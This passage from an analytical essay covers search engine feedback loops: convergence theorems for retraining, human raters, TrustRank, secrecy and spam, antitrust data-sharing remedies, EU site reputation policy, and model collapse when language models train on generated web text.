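Pooling all past data also satisfies a much more general theorem, from Farina and Perdomo's *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. It rests on regret, the loss that a learner could have avoided by using the best single model throughout:

regret = total loss of the models used − total loss of the best fixed model on the same data

A learner is called no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero whatever data arrive. In the toy model at k = 3, pooled retraining has a regret of 8.1 after the first round because the engine starts by relying entirely on the signal. After twenty rounds the total is only 8.3, or 0.41 per round, and the average keeps falling.

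The cycle between 0.873 and 0.127 does much worse. Its average error is 3.0, whereas a fixed weight of 0.222 would have had an error of 0.778 on the same data. Its regret therefore grows by 2.2 per round forever.

Farina and Perdomo proved that the models produced by any no-regret learner, used in equal proportions, form a stable mixture. No single fixed model beats the mixture on the data the mixture produces by more than a margin that shrinks with the regret per round. The result requires bounded losses but assumes nothing about how people respond. They may react very strongly, or change their behavior completely when the model crosses a cutoff.

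This follows from comparing the learner's models with any fixed rival. On the data that arrived, the rival's average advantage is at most the regret divided by the number of rounds T. But stability concerns average performance on the distribution D(θ) that each model θ produces, and the sample that arrived may have favoured one side by luck. The learner chose its model before seeing each round's sample, so the effect of luck in that round has an expected value of zero, whatever happened earlier. The running total of these effects is a martingale, and here its average per round tends to zero. The argument never compares the distributions produced by different models, so it doesn't matter how far apart they are.

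The theorem permits endless change. In the earlier example, all links turn fake once the engine's trust in them reaches ½. Pooling replaces the endless 1, 0, 1, 0 with 1, 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and so on, which approaches ½. The engine's trust then hardly changes and its error approaches ¼, as low as any fixed trust could achieve, but every link on the web still switches between fake and honest in every round.

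It doesn't ensure quality either. Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can be accurate on average for every group of cases and still have the highest possible error. For example, if an event happens with whatever probability the forecaster announces, announcing 50% is perfectly calibrated and stable but gives a squared error of ¼, the maximum. Announcing 0% or 100% would give no error.

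Google's record is compatible with this theorem, but so are many other possible records. A no-regret learner could easily produce the ups and downs in product reviews that Search Engine Land compared to a game of Whac-A-Mole. Nobody outside Google can calculate its regret, because that requires scoring many fixed rankers on each period's data. Matching the best fixed ranker would also be a low standard over two decades, because no single ranker is likely to suit both the web of 2003 and the web of 2023. An engine could therefore beat every fixed ranker and still serve searchers badly.

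The engine's side has problems as well. The standard methods with proven low regret need a convex loss, which neural networks such as RankBrain lack. Randomly switching models between searches might not produce the right data, since publishers respond to their rank over weeks or months. A second version of Farina and Perdomo's theorem avoids this problem by letting the data depend on the whole history of models, but it guarantees only that no fixed model would have had a lower average loss on that history.

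In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo showed that the number of models an engine must try before it finds a stable mixture grows roughly as d × log(1/accuracy), where d is the number of weights. They also proved that no method can do much better in the worst case. For a hundred weights and an accuracy of 0.01, that is about 460 models, ignoring constants. Trying that many would take some 45 years at the pace of Google's substantial updates in 2022 and 2023, but less than a year if each of the roughly 500 improvements that Google expected to make in 2011 counted as a new model.

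They also proved that if ρ is at most 1, an engine can replace a slightly stronger kind of stable mixture with a single stable model by averaging the weights. So the mixture matters most when the response is strong or abrupt.

### Can quality survive strong feedback?

Hardt's *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* concerns what retraining settles on, which makes it more useful for judging search results. It assumes that the average outcome for pages with features X has two parts:

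average outcome = α f*(X) + β f(X)

Here f is the model in use and f* is a stable signal, a part of the outcome that the model does not influence, such as the quality of a page. The numbers α and β are the strengths of the signal and the feedback (this β is unrelated to the one in ρ). The engine minimises squared error plus a penalty of δ times the squared prediction, which discourages large predictions.

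For pages with given features, write m for the average outcome. The new prediction p then minimises (p − m)² + δp². At the minimum the slope, 2(p − m) + 2δp, is zero, so p = m/(1 + δ). Putting in the two parts of m gives the update

f′ = (αf* + βf)/(1 + δ)

Each retraining multiplies the distance from the resting point by β/(1 + δ), so retraining always settles if the penalty δ is large enough. The resting point is αf*/(1 + δ − β), a multiple of f*. The predictions there are on the wrong scale, but they put pages in the right order, which is all that ranking requires.

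Suppose page A has a quality of 1 and page B a quality of 2, but the engine starts by predicting 4 for A and 0 for B. Let α be 1 and β be 2.

| Retrainings | A, no penalty | B, no penalty | A, δ = 3 | B, δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 2.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 19 | 6 | 1.38 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 39 | 14 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 79 | 30 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Eventually | no limit | no limit | 0.50 | 1.00 |

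Without a penalty, the engine keeps the worse page on top, and its confidence in that ranking keeps rising. A penalty of 3 puts B first after four retrainings.

Rescaling all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each retraining also works, however strong the positive feedback. Hardt proved that the predictions then turn towards the stable signal, and that the tangent of half the angle between them falls to at most β/(α + β) of its previous value each round. Strong feedback slows this turn but doesn't prevent it, unless the predictions start exactly opposite to the signal.

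Hardt writes that if clicks depend 90% on the platform's ranking and 10% on quality, repeated training will still "settle on item quality eventually", but this can take a long time. With α = 0.1, β = 0.9, no penalty and the same starting predictions, B overtakes A at the sixteenth retraining, which takes about a year and a half at one update every five weeks.

In principle the engine could skip the wait. In the table, A's prediction with the penalty falls by 1.75 and then by half as much. The ratio of the second fall to the first equals β/(1 + δ), so β must be 2, and the engine can subtract the feedback to recover the quality. This works only if neither quality nor feedback changes between the two retrainings.

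**Clicks.** How useful a page is to the people who find it does not depend much on the ranker, so clicks plausibly contain a stable signal. But the usual model of clicks multiplies a result's quality by the chance that people see it, whereas Hardt's main formula adds the ranker's influence to the stable signal. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, but the effect of position still jumps when two pages trade places, rather than changing in proportion to the predicted score. An engine that sorts by raw clicks can therefore keep either of two orders, as in the earlier example of pages with 400 and 250 clicks. This couldn't happen under Hardt's premise with a suitable penalty.

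The feedback may also be stronger for some pages than for others. Hardt extends the theorem to this case, but the extended version doesn't guarantee the right order. With α = 1 and a penalty of 3, a page of quality 1 with β = 3 settles at a prediction of 1, while a page of quality 2 with β = 1 settles at 0.67. Unequal feedback is a realistic worry, because the first result lost more clicks when moved down if Google showed shopping boxes. The engine must also keep getting data on every kind of page, but pages it never shows get no clicks. Correcting for position and testing new pages would bring an engine closer to the premise, but fake clicks would still violate it.

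If an engine tries to predict how many links a page will attract, Hardt's premise is reasonable for honest links. Some people link to a page because it is good, and others because it ranked high enough for them to find it.

But search engines mainly used links as evidence of quality, and the premise fails for that use once publishers fake links. Hardt allows the model to change how many pages have a given feature, but the relationship between the feature and quality must stay the same apart from the βf term. In the toy model, the average quality of pages with signal s is s/(1 + k²w²). At k = 3, that is 0.92 × s when the engine gives the signal a weight of 0.1, and 0.10 × s when the weight is 1, so the same number of links indicates lower average quality when the engine gives links more weight. The premise fails for keyword-stuffed text for the same reason.

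A penalty can still help where the theorem does not apply. With δ = 1, the toy ranker at k = 3 settles at a weight of 0.287. Its error is 0.569, slightly below the 0.596 at the stable point without a penalty. But a real ranker has many signals and should put less relative weight on those that publishers fake than it would on an honest web, so returning to the relative weights that suited the web of 1998 would be a mistake.

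### Several search engines at once

Google is not the only engine that publishers write for, and its updates may change the pages that Bing ranks. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, describe such influences with a grid of numbers. Each entry is a limit on how far a unit change in one engine's model can move another engine's best fit. Here is a grid with invented numbers:

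| | Change in Google's model | Change in Bing's model |
|---|---|---|
| Google's best fit moves by | 0.6 | 0 |
| Bing's best fit moves by | 2 | 0.1 |

If every engine retrains in every round, disturbances eventually grow or shrink by a constant factor each round, called the grid's spectral radius. Mahrous and Di Pietro proved that all the engines settle if their losses are strongly convex and this factor is below 1. With a single engine, the condition on the factor reduces to the original one, that ρ is below 1.

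The factor here is 0.6. Google's large influence on Bing does not raise it, because Bing has no influence on Google. An older test takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which gives 2.09, so it would not have guaranteed that this pair settles. Bing's model can still move far from its resting point before it settles. If Google's model starts one unit from its resting point and Bing's starts at rest, Bing's model moves 2 units away, then returns to 1.4, 0.86 and 0.52. If Bing's influence on Google were above 0.18, the factor would exceed 1 and the guarantee would no longer hold.

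Bing's product reviews may be a real case. Their affiliate links dropped sharply in 2023, and Bevendorff and colleagues could not tell whether Microsoft or Google caused the drop. Google sends far more visitors, so a site that loses its rank there may no longer be worth running, and if it shuts down, it disappears from Bing too. Fortune (2024) reported that Google had the most effective countermeasures of the engines in the study, although spammers eventually got around them. Bing could therefore plausibly have benefited from Google's countermeasures. Someone could test this by checking whether the sites that left Bing's results had shut down, which would suggest a shared cause, or were still online and had only lost rank on Bing.

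Even a confirmed windfall would give only a rough estimate of one entry in the grid. Mahrous and Di Pietro point out that the entries describe what would happen under models nobody used, and that a common shock can look like influence. Cheaper AI-written text, for example, would affect both engines.

Above the threshold, they constructed noisy examples in which any learner that sees only its own data keeps losing at a steady rate for a limited number of rounds. They do not claim that all such systems behave this way, or that a system that fails their test must be unstable.

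In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) studied several learners who predict the same outcome and push it away from their predictions. Small enough adjustments lead them all to a stable solution that is also optimal. But for any fixed size of adjustment, a large enough combined influence can produce mathematical chaos, where tiny differences at the start grow until prediction becomes impossible. Adding learners increases the combined influence, but because Google dominates search, adding smaller engines would probably change it little. New spammers and new technology would also make search results irregular, so irregular results are not evidence of chaos.

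Farina and Perdomo's theorem also covers several learners. If every engine has low regret, none could have done better on average with a fixed ranker, however strongly the engines influence each other. As with a single engine, this holds even if the rankings or the web never settle.

| Result | Key premise | Guarantee | Verdict for search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | The web responds gradually, by a fixed rule, and comes to rest if the ranker does | Retraining settles if the joint response is weak enough | Fits the delays, but not new technology or publishers who keep overtaking each other |
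| Lee and Zrnic | Part of the web changes independently, and the rest responds by a fixed rule | The ranker tracks a moving stable point | The closest description of a drifting web, but hard to test |
| Khorsandi and colleagues | The response rule is fixed and only slightly too strong | Old data can make retraining settle | Plausible for short histories, as in Navboost, but old data go stale |
| Farina and Perdomo | The engine has low regret | No fixed ranker would have done better on the same data | Compatible with the record, but rules out little and promises no quality |
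| Hardt | Outcomes combine a fixed signal with feedback from the prediction | Retraining finds the order of the stable signal | Partly fits clicks; fails for links and text that publishers fake |
| Mahrous and Di Pietro | Influence among the engines dies out | All the engines settle | Google may have influenced Bing, but nobody has measured the feedback |
| Piliouras and Yu | Several learners push the same outcome away from their predictions | They settle with small adjustments; chaos is possible with strong influence | No evidence that it describes search |

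## What kept search results usable?

People continued to use Google even though spam kept returning to its results. The convergence theorems do not explain why, since a ranker can serve searchers fairly well without ever settling, and settling does not guarantee that it serves them well.

Search results stayed usable partly because many searches were never worth attacking. A spammer earns almost nothing from someone looking up a local library's opening hours. Engines needed defences for the searches that do bring in money, but it is much easier to show that these defences existed than that they worked.

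### Raters who cannot move a page

Google pays roughly 16,000 people, mostly through contractors, to judge search results. They follow guidelines of over 160 pages, which Google has published in full since 2015. Raters give two scores. Page quality covers a page's purpose, who is responsible for it and their reputation, while "needs met" covers how well a result would satisfy someone who typed a particular query. In side-by-side tests, raters see the results of two rankings and say which they prefer. Google says it ran 124,942 of these tests in 2023 and launched 4,781 changes.

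Raters could never judge the whole web, but a small number of them can compare two rankers. If they prefer the new ranker's results in 52% of 10,000 independent comparisons, the standard error is half a percentage point, so a lead that large would very rarely occur by chance.

Google says that a rating does not change the rank of the page that received it. Ratings still affect ranking, because Google's engineers fit many signals to raters' scores, and Panda learned from testers' answers. But the scores serve as labels rather than signals, so a publisher would waste money by bribing a rater. A bought link counts for the page it points to, while a page that impresses a rater gains only a tiny share of the benefit, because the rating affects every page with similar features. The page also has to be in the sample. A million scores spread over an index of 100 billion pages would reach at most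 one page in 100,000, though raters see pages that rank well far more often than that.

Spammers benefit from imitating whatever the fitted signals associate with high scores. The signals then become less useful while the ratings stay fairly reliable, so engineers can see the two diverge. Raters therefore help engineers detect manipulation, though they don't prevent it.

Raters notice only what a person can see in a few minutes. They can check whether a review of air purifiers names its author and shows photographs, but not whether anyone used the purifiers. Because the rating guidelines are public, publishers can use them as a checklist and add an impressive author biography to a worthless article. If most raters make the same mistake, every model fitted to their scores will repeat it, and the tests will not reveal it.

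Lehman's sworn testimony is good evidence that Google relied on raters to choose among ranking changes, but it doesn't show how much worse the results would have been without them. Having raters is evidently not enough to keep results usable. Microsoft had trained its ranker on human judgements since RankNet, yet in 2022 and 2023 Bing returned far more affiliate pages than Google for the same product searches.

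### Trust from 178 sites

A search engine can also use links to extend a small number of human judgements to other pages. In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) relied on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones, because their authors have little reason to. They called this approximate isolation. A site that many trusted sites link to is therefore probably good.

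They tested the method on the same AltaVista crawl that Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina later searched for link farms. To find useful starting points, or seeds, they reversed every link and computed PageRank on the result, so a site scored well if a reader could reach many other sites from it. Many of the top sites were spam, because spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a large public catalogue of websites, including its links. The researchers took the top 25,000 sites and dropped those that no major web directory listed, which left about 7,900. Gyöngyi then examined the first 1,250 by hand and kept 178. Each had an identifiable organisation in charge, such as a government department, a university or a company, so it was unlikely to turn into spam soon afterwards.

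The next step is PageRank with one change. The share of score that every page normally receives for free goes only to the seeds:

trust(A) = 0.85 × [trust(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + trust(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)] + 0.15 × d(A)

As before, T₁ to Tₙ are the sites that link to A, and C(T) is the number of links on T. The term d(A) is 1/178 for a seed and zero for any other site. Trust shrinks with each link away from a seed, because the chance that somebody has linked to a bad site grows. The researchers repeated the calculation 20 times.

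To test TrustRank, its developers sorted all the sites by PageRank into twenty groups with equal total scores and drew 50 sites from each. Of these 1,000 sites, 748 were usable, including 135 spam sites. Almost 20% of the sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, as were about half in the ninth and tenth groups. When the developers formed groups of the same sizes by TrustRank, the top five contained practically no spam. Spam sites from the second PageRank group fell by seven groups on average under TrustRank, while reputable sites mostly stayed where they were.

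TrustRank helped much less with the rest of the web. In its top ten groups, 86% of the sampled sites were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample, and 45% of the good sites fell outside those groups. Over 13 million sites had no incoming links, so no trust could reach them.

Spammers can target the seeds and their neighbours. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe "honey pots", pages that offer something useful, such as copies of Unix documentation, but also contain hidden links to spam. Honest sites link to the documentation, and their trust flows on to the spam. The cloned directories would have been ideal seeds if nobody had checked them. Spammers can also gain trust more directly by renting a section of a respected newspaper's site, a practice Google now calls site reputation abuse.

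The choice of seeds also favours institutions and sites the chooser can read. Gyöngyi, who had learned to spot spam by watching experts, could not properly evaluate 43 of the sampled sites, mainly East Asian ones with no English translation. *Topical TrustRank* (2006) pointed out that the method favours larger communities of sites, and proposed computing trust separately for each topic. A good site about an obscure subject may still receive no trust if no university or ministry links to it or to sites that lead to it.

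The test used a single crawl, made before any spammer could have reacted to TrustRank. In 2025, Kim described PageRank as a signal of distance from a known good source, which is better evidence that the idea lasted. Google is unlikely to have kept such a signal for so long if it were useless, but nobody outside the company knows how much spam it stops.

### Keeping publishers guessing

Google tells publishers a good deal about what it wants but keeps its ranking weights, its thresholds and most of its spam signals secret. Delay can also make it harder for publishers to learn what affects rank. A publisher who sees the effect of each change within a day can test thirty changes a month, but only one if the effect takes a month to appear. *Ranking Documents*, a patent granted to Google in 2012, describes temporarily moving a page's rank in misleading ways after a suspicious change, sometimes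 lowering it when the change should have raised it, though the patent doesn't show that Google ever did this.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) showed that secrecy can backfire as a defence against gaming. It defined the "price of opacity" as a classifier's error when people have to guess at it from examples, minus its error when they can see it. For classifiers designed with gaming in mind, the paper proved a condition under which this price is positive, meaning that the classifier would make fewer errors if people could see it.

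An invented example shows how this happens. In it, pages have true scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, those at 0.5 or above are good, and SEO can add up to 0.3 to a page's score. To account for SEO, the search engine sets its cutoff at 0.8. If publishers know the cutoff, every good page can reach it and no bad page can. If the cutoff is secret and publishers believe it is 0.7, they do only enough SEO to reach 0.7, so every good page with a true score below 0.8 fails. Secrecy therefore excludes 60% of the good pages without excluding any more bad ones.

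The answer changes if spammers can do more than the search engine's designers planned for. A spammer who can raise a page's score by 0.5 can bring a page with a true score of 0.3 up to a known cutoff of 0.8, but fails if misled into stopping at 0.7. This is the case Google worries about. But spammers are also best placed to find a hidden cutoff, because they can test hundreds of throwaway sites and lose nothing when most of them fail. The owner of one honest site cannot experiment like that, so secrecy may mislead honest publishers for longer than it misleads spammers.

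A leak in May 2024 might have tested how much secrecy matters. Two SEO specialists, Rand Fishkin and Mike King, published analyses of internal Google documentation that had been publicly accessible for some weeks. It listed over 14,000 attributes, including several that count clicks and one called "siteAuthority". Google warned against drawing conclusions from outdated or incomplete information. The documentation didn't include weights or show which attributes were in use, so a spammer could learn from it what to try but not how much it would help. A surge in spam afterwards would have been evidence that secrecy matters, but the absence of an obvious surge is poor evidence that it doesn't, because the most useful facts had not leaked.

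The leak did damage Google's credibility with site owners, some of whom had heard its representatives deny using anything like a site-wide authority score. The stronger argument against secrecy is that a publisher who loses most of their visitors can't tell whether Google found a real fault, made a mistake or changed its mind, and neither can a researcher.

### The data that rivals may see

In an antitrust case unrelated to spam, an American court has ordered Google to disclose some of what it conceals. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. The remedies followed in September 2025 and the final judgment that December.

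Google must give qualified competitors a one-time release of data from its index. According to the legal information site FindLaw, this covers a list of the pages Google has crawled, when it added or updated them, and their spam scores. Google does not have to share its popularity and quality signals, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect*. It must also share data on how people use its results, but only a limited number of times and with privacy safeguards. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* says this data includes which links people click and how long they hover over them. The court called such data "the bread and butter of Google's scale advantage".

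Google objects that disclosure would help spammers, an objection that is most plausible for the spam scores. The release does not include the program that computes the scores, but someone could train an imitation of it on a long list of pages with their scores. A spammer who obtained the list could test a million drafts against the imitation overnight without publishing any of them, whereas now each test requires publishing a page and waiting. The imitation would become less accurate as Google changed its system, and the spammer could not update it because the index data are released only once.

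The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia still ordered the release of the spam scores, and dealt with the risk mainly by restricting who can receive the data. Under its December 2025 opinion, a qualified competitor must meet security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to national security and show a plan to compete. Google wanted competitors to prove all this again every year, because the incentives for "mischief" would be enormous. The plaintiffs called that red tape and preferred to investigate when suspicion arose. The judge sided with Google, reasoning that by the time anyone had grounds for an audit, the harm would probably be done. The concern was mostly about firms that would take the data and never compete, but yearly checks would also make it harder for a spammer to pose as a search engine.

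Some critics think the release is too small to matter. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that rivals could replicate these inputs themselves and would still have to spend heavily on building an index. If so, the spam risk and the benefit to competition are both limited because a list of pages goes out of date.

Google's warning about spam is still a prediction, and both sides have appealed. In July 2026 the enforcers asked the appeals court to reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports that in October Google urged the court to throw out the monopoly ruling. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google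 Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

The European Union has a similar dispute over its Digital Markets Act (DMA), a law that restricts the largest online platforms and requires Google to share anonymised ranking, query, click and view data with other firms. Google appealed in September 2026, but on different grounds, complaining that the order would expose people's search history "without sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*).

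### Penalties and payments

When automatic systems fail, Google can impose a manual action, a penalty that a human reviewer applies to all or part of a site. It can be severe, as it was for J.C. Penney in 2011, and the owner has to ask Google to lift it. Under Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), an owner who hides the offending pages from search must still write to Google and explain. Moving the pages to another folder on the same site may count as an attempt to evade the rules and bring a wider penalty.

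There are few measurements of what these penalties achieve. In January 2025 a German SEO blogger, Christian Kunz, noticed that a search for discount codes, which used to return many news sites, no longer showed such third-party content at the top. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025) reproduced his screenshot, and the same site's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To Europe* (2025) had reported a similar observation from Italy a week earlier. These observations show that a manual action works quickly on its target, but not what replaced the missing pages or whether the replacements had better discount codes.

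The best measurements concern how sellers get paid. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (*Click Trajectories*, 2011) bought goods advertised in spam email and traced the payments. Just three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised drugs, copied luxury goods and software in the study. Sellers can easily replace a seized web address, but few banks will take them on as customers. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (*Priceless*, 2012) then studied what happened when brand owners made test purchases and complained to the card networks. Banks closed the sellers' accounts, often within weeks, and several sales programmes shut down or struggled to take payments.

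That research followed email spam, but some of the same pharmacy businesses also paid people to bring in customers from search engines. Its findings also fit the case of GR, the network of hacked sites that never recovered from the FBI's action in 2011. In both cases the spammers lost their income and could not get it back by opening another site. The evidence of a lasting effect is stronger here than for any ranking update.

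Cutting off payments is mainly an option against crime. A card network has grounds to cut off a seller of counterfeit handbags but not the publisher of a lazy review of headphones. Affiliate programmes could put pressure on such publishers by paying lower commissions, but that may favour those who fake their reviews. In April 2020 Amazon cut its commission on furniture from 8% to 3%. Suppose that before the cut, a review earned $100 whether or not anyone had tested the furniture, and that an honest review cost $60 to produce and a fake one $5. After the cut, both earn $37.50, so the honest reviewer loses $22.50 on each review while the fake one still makes $32.50. To reduce spam, a merchant would have to tell honest reviews from fake ones, which is the same problem the search engine faced.

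### Who decides what counts as spam?

The European Commission objects to Google's site reputation policy mainly because Google can remove a newspaper's income by declaring part of its site to be spam, which gives it power over newspapers whatever its motives. JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) quotes the Commission's view that the policy appears to affect "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites". News publishers run sponsored sections, product reviews and pages of discount codes with commercial partners, which help pay for reporting. The inquiry concerned Google's duties under the Digital Markets Act to rank sites without discrimination and treat businesses fairly. Teresa Ribera, a vice-president of the Commission, said it would check that publishers were not losing revenue "at a difficult time for the industry", according to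 SBC News (2025).

Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* argues that a payday lender who rents space on a respected site misleads readers and causes the ranking system to treat the lender's page as the site's own. The post adds that a German court had already dismissed a similar claim and found the policy valid, reasonable and consistently applied, and that many small creators supported it. Some of those creators resented the inquiry. An article in PPC Land says that large publishers got a Commission investigation, while independent publishers who had lost their traffic to earlier updates got a meeting.

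Rented pages can make results worse, and it can still be wrong for Google alone to decide which of a newspaper's business partners are acceptable. Google also has its own interest in how results are ranked. In a separate decision in July 2026, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), the European Commission found that Google ranks its own shopping, flight and hotel services more favourably than the same law allows.

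Google offered changes to its site reputation policy in May 2026 and announced them on 28 August. According to Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), since 30 August manual actions under the policy have no longer affected results for people searching from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead separate the rented section from its host, so that over time the section ranks on its own merits. Publishers who fail to get a penalty lifted can take some disputes to mediation. The penalties continue outside the area. Dobler (2026) reports in *Google-Mails* that in November Google was writing to sites it had penalised earlier to tell them that those penalties no longer applied in the area.

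*Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (Meijer, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman welcoming "the repeal of this policy", while Google says it is still committed to the policy and has adjusted how it enforces it. The Commission said it would monitor the new arrangement, and a breach of the DMA can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Google still fears that a broad reading of the law could stop it from acting against real threats. ITIF, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, presents the change as a cost of the law in *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026).

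Separating a rented section from its host site's reputation resembles Penguin's change from punishing bad links to ignoring them. It is a similarly weak deterrent, because a rented section that Google catches loses only the reputation it borrowed.

The compromise also means that two sets of penalties apply to the same web at the same time, which search researchers rarely get to study. Researchers could run identical searches for loans and discount codes from Berlin and Boston, compare the results with those from before 30 August, and have people judge which were more useful without knowing where they came from. This would measure how manual actions affect the results, but not how well they deter publishers from renting out their sites, because a publisher with readers on both continents decides what to produce based on its income from both.

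## Do the lessons carry over to language models trained on the web?

Google can demote a page it distrusts, but it is harder to correct a language model that has already learned from the page. Such models learn by predicting the next word in text that developers collect mostly from the web. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, earlier models have written a growing share of that text.

This creates two loops. In the first, new models train on the output of earlier ones, usually without anyone intending it. In the second, people write pages to change what a chatbot tells its users, much as publishers write for search engines. *Technohybridism* (2026) draws a related distinction between the closed loop of training and an open social loop, in which people and institutions choose which machine-written text stays in circulation.

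### Training on the output of earlier models

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of model collapse. A model trained on other models' output first loses the tails of the original distribution, meaning its rare words, facts and styles. After many rounds, its output may have little variety and little resemblance to the original. The researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later models predicted real articles less well. By the fifth round, a prompt about medieval church towers produced text about something translated into a hundred languages. When the researchers kept a random tenth of the original text in every round, the models lost only a little accuracy.

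Chance alone can cause the loss. If a word makes up one in a million words of the original text, and the next model trains on a million words of output, the word has a 37% chance of never appearing in that output. If it doesn't appear, a model that copies the observed frequencies will never produce it again. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that the number of training rounds before such a model stops producing a word grows roughly in proportion to how often the word occurred in the original text. The model would therefore keep common words for a very long time but could soon lose a fact that appears on only three web pages.

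This collapse differs from the instability in the convergence theorems. With unlimited data, the best fit to a model's own output is the same model, so every model that trains only on its own output is performatively stable. Collapse occurs because real training sets are finite. Shumailov and colleagues add that a network's limited flexibility and imperfect training can also cause errors that accumulate over the rounds.

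Their mathematical results assume that each generation's output replaces the previous data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that developers tend to add new data to what they already have. The researchers trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories. Error rose when each model's output replaced the earlier text, but stayed level or fell when they kept the original stories and all later output.

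They explained the difference with a linear model. If data accumulate, the batch added in round i makes up 1/i of the pool, so its effect on the model is divided by i and its random error adds only 1/i² units to the squared error. The total over all rounds, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds 1.65 units. If each batch instead replaces the last, every round adds a full unit. A larger training set reduces the error, but without the original data the error still grows without limit.

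| Training data in each round | Squared error after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Latest model's output only | 10 | 100 |
| Latest model's output only, in growing amounts | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Original data and all later output | 1.55 | 1.63 |

The figures are multiples of the first model's error. Image models did less well, as their error rose slowly even when data accumulated, and the faces they generated lost details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes that accumulating synthetic data can leave a model worse than one trained only on real data, so avoiding collapse is a fairly low standard.

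### Two reasons to keep old data, or not

Hardt, whose theorem on stable signals covers rankers that learn from clicks, also applied the idea to language models. Here the stable signal is real text. Hardt assumes unlimited data, which removes sampling error, and asks how quickly a model that starts out wrong approaches the real distribution of next words. If a share λ of each new training set comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh real text, then

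new error = λ × old error

With 10% fresh text in each round, the error falls below a hundredth of its starting value after 44 rounds. The error still tends to zero if the fresh share shrinks over time, provided the shares add up to infinity, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite and the error never falls below half its starting value.

Correction is much slower if the developer keeps all past data. Suppose each round adds r units of real text and g units of generated text to the pool. After t rounds, the error is proportional to

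t^(−r/(r+g))

If r is 1 and g is 9, the exponent is −0.1. After 1,000 rounds, the error is still about half its starting value, up to a constant. If the initial pool is as large as one round's additions, the error is 52% of its starting value. Reducing it to a hundredth of its starting value would take on the order of 10²⁰ rounds.

Keeping old data helps in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' analysis because the first pool of data is good and protects later models from random errors. It hurts in Hardt's analysis because the first pool is bad and keeps pulling later models back towards its mistakes. If the first pool consists entirely of accurate real text, the error in Hardt's analysis is zero and stays there. A developer with a good archive from 2022 is in that position for grammar or medieval history, but not for a drug whose recommended dose has changed since. The old pages about that drug are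 now wrong, and models trained on them will keep producing more wrong pages.

Hardt's slow rate also depends on adding the same amount of text each round. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues report that Meta's first three Llama models trained on 1.4, 2 and 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). If the pool doubles each round and a tenth of each addition is real, new real text makes up 5% of the pool after each round, and the error falls to a hundredth of its starting value in 90 rounds.

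Later work has made collapse look easier to avoid. Earlier theory, summarised in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), held that developers had to keep a non-negligible share of real data to prevent it. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) studies repeated estimates of the mean and spread of a bell curve, including sampling error. It proves that in this setting any fixed share of real data above zero prevents collapse, and so does a share that shrinks to zero slowly enough, although the estimates of the mean converge more slowly as the share approaches zero. *ForTIFAI* (2025) changes the training loss instead of the data, and reports that this reduced collapse in tests that included Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3.

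*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that recovery is "nearly impossible" once a model has collapsed. That is right for a developer who has only the collapsed model's output, since a word the model no longer produces cannot return without outside text. But in Hardt's analysis, a steady supply of fresh real text corrects a model from any starting point, including a collapsed one.

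### How much of the web do models write?

How much this matters depends on the sizes of r and g. Most attempts to measure them use Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the public web that many developers use for training. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million of its pages from 2019 to 2026. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, took 490,000 English pages from the same archive. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole sites and counted only those where models had written most of the prose. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used the Internet Archive to sample newly published sites.

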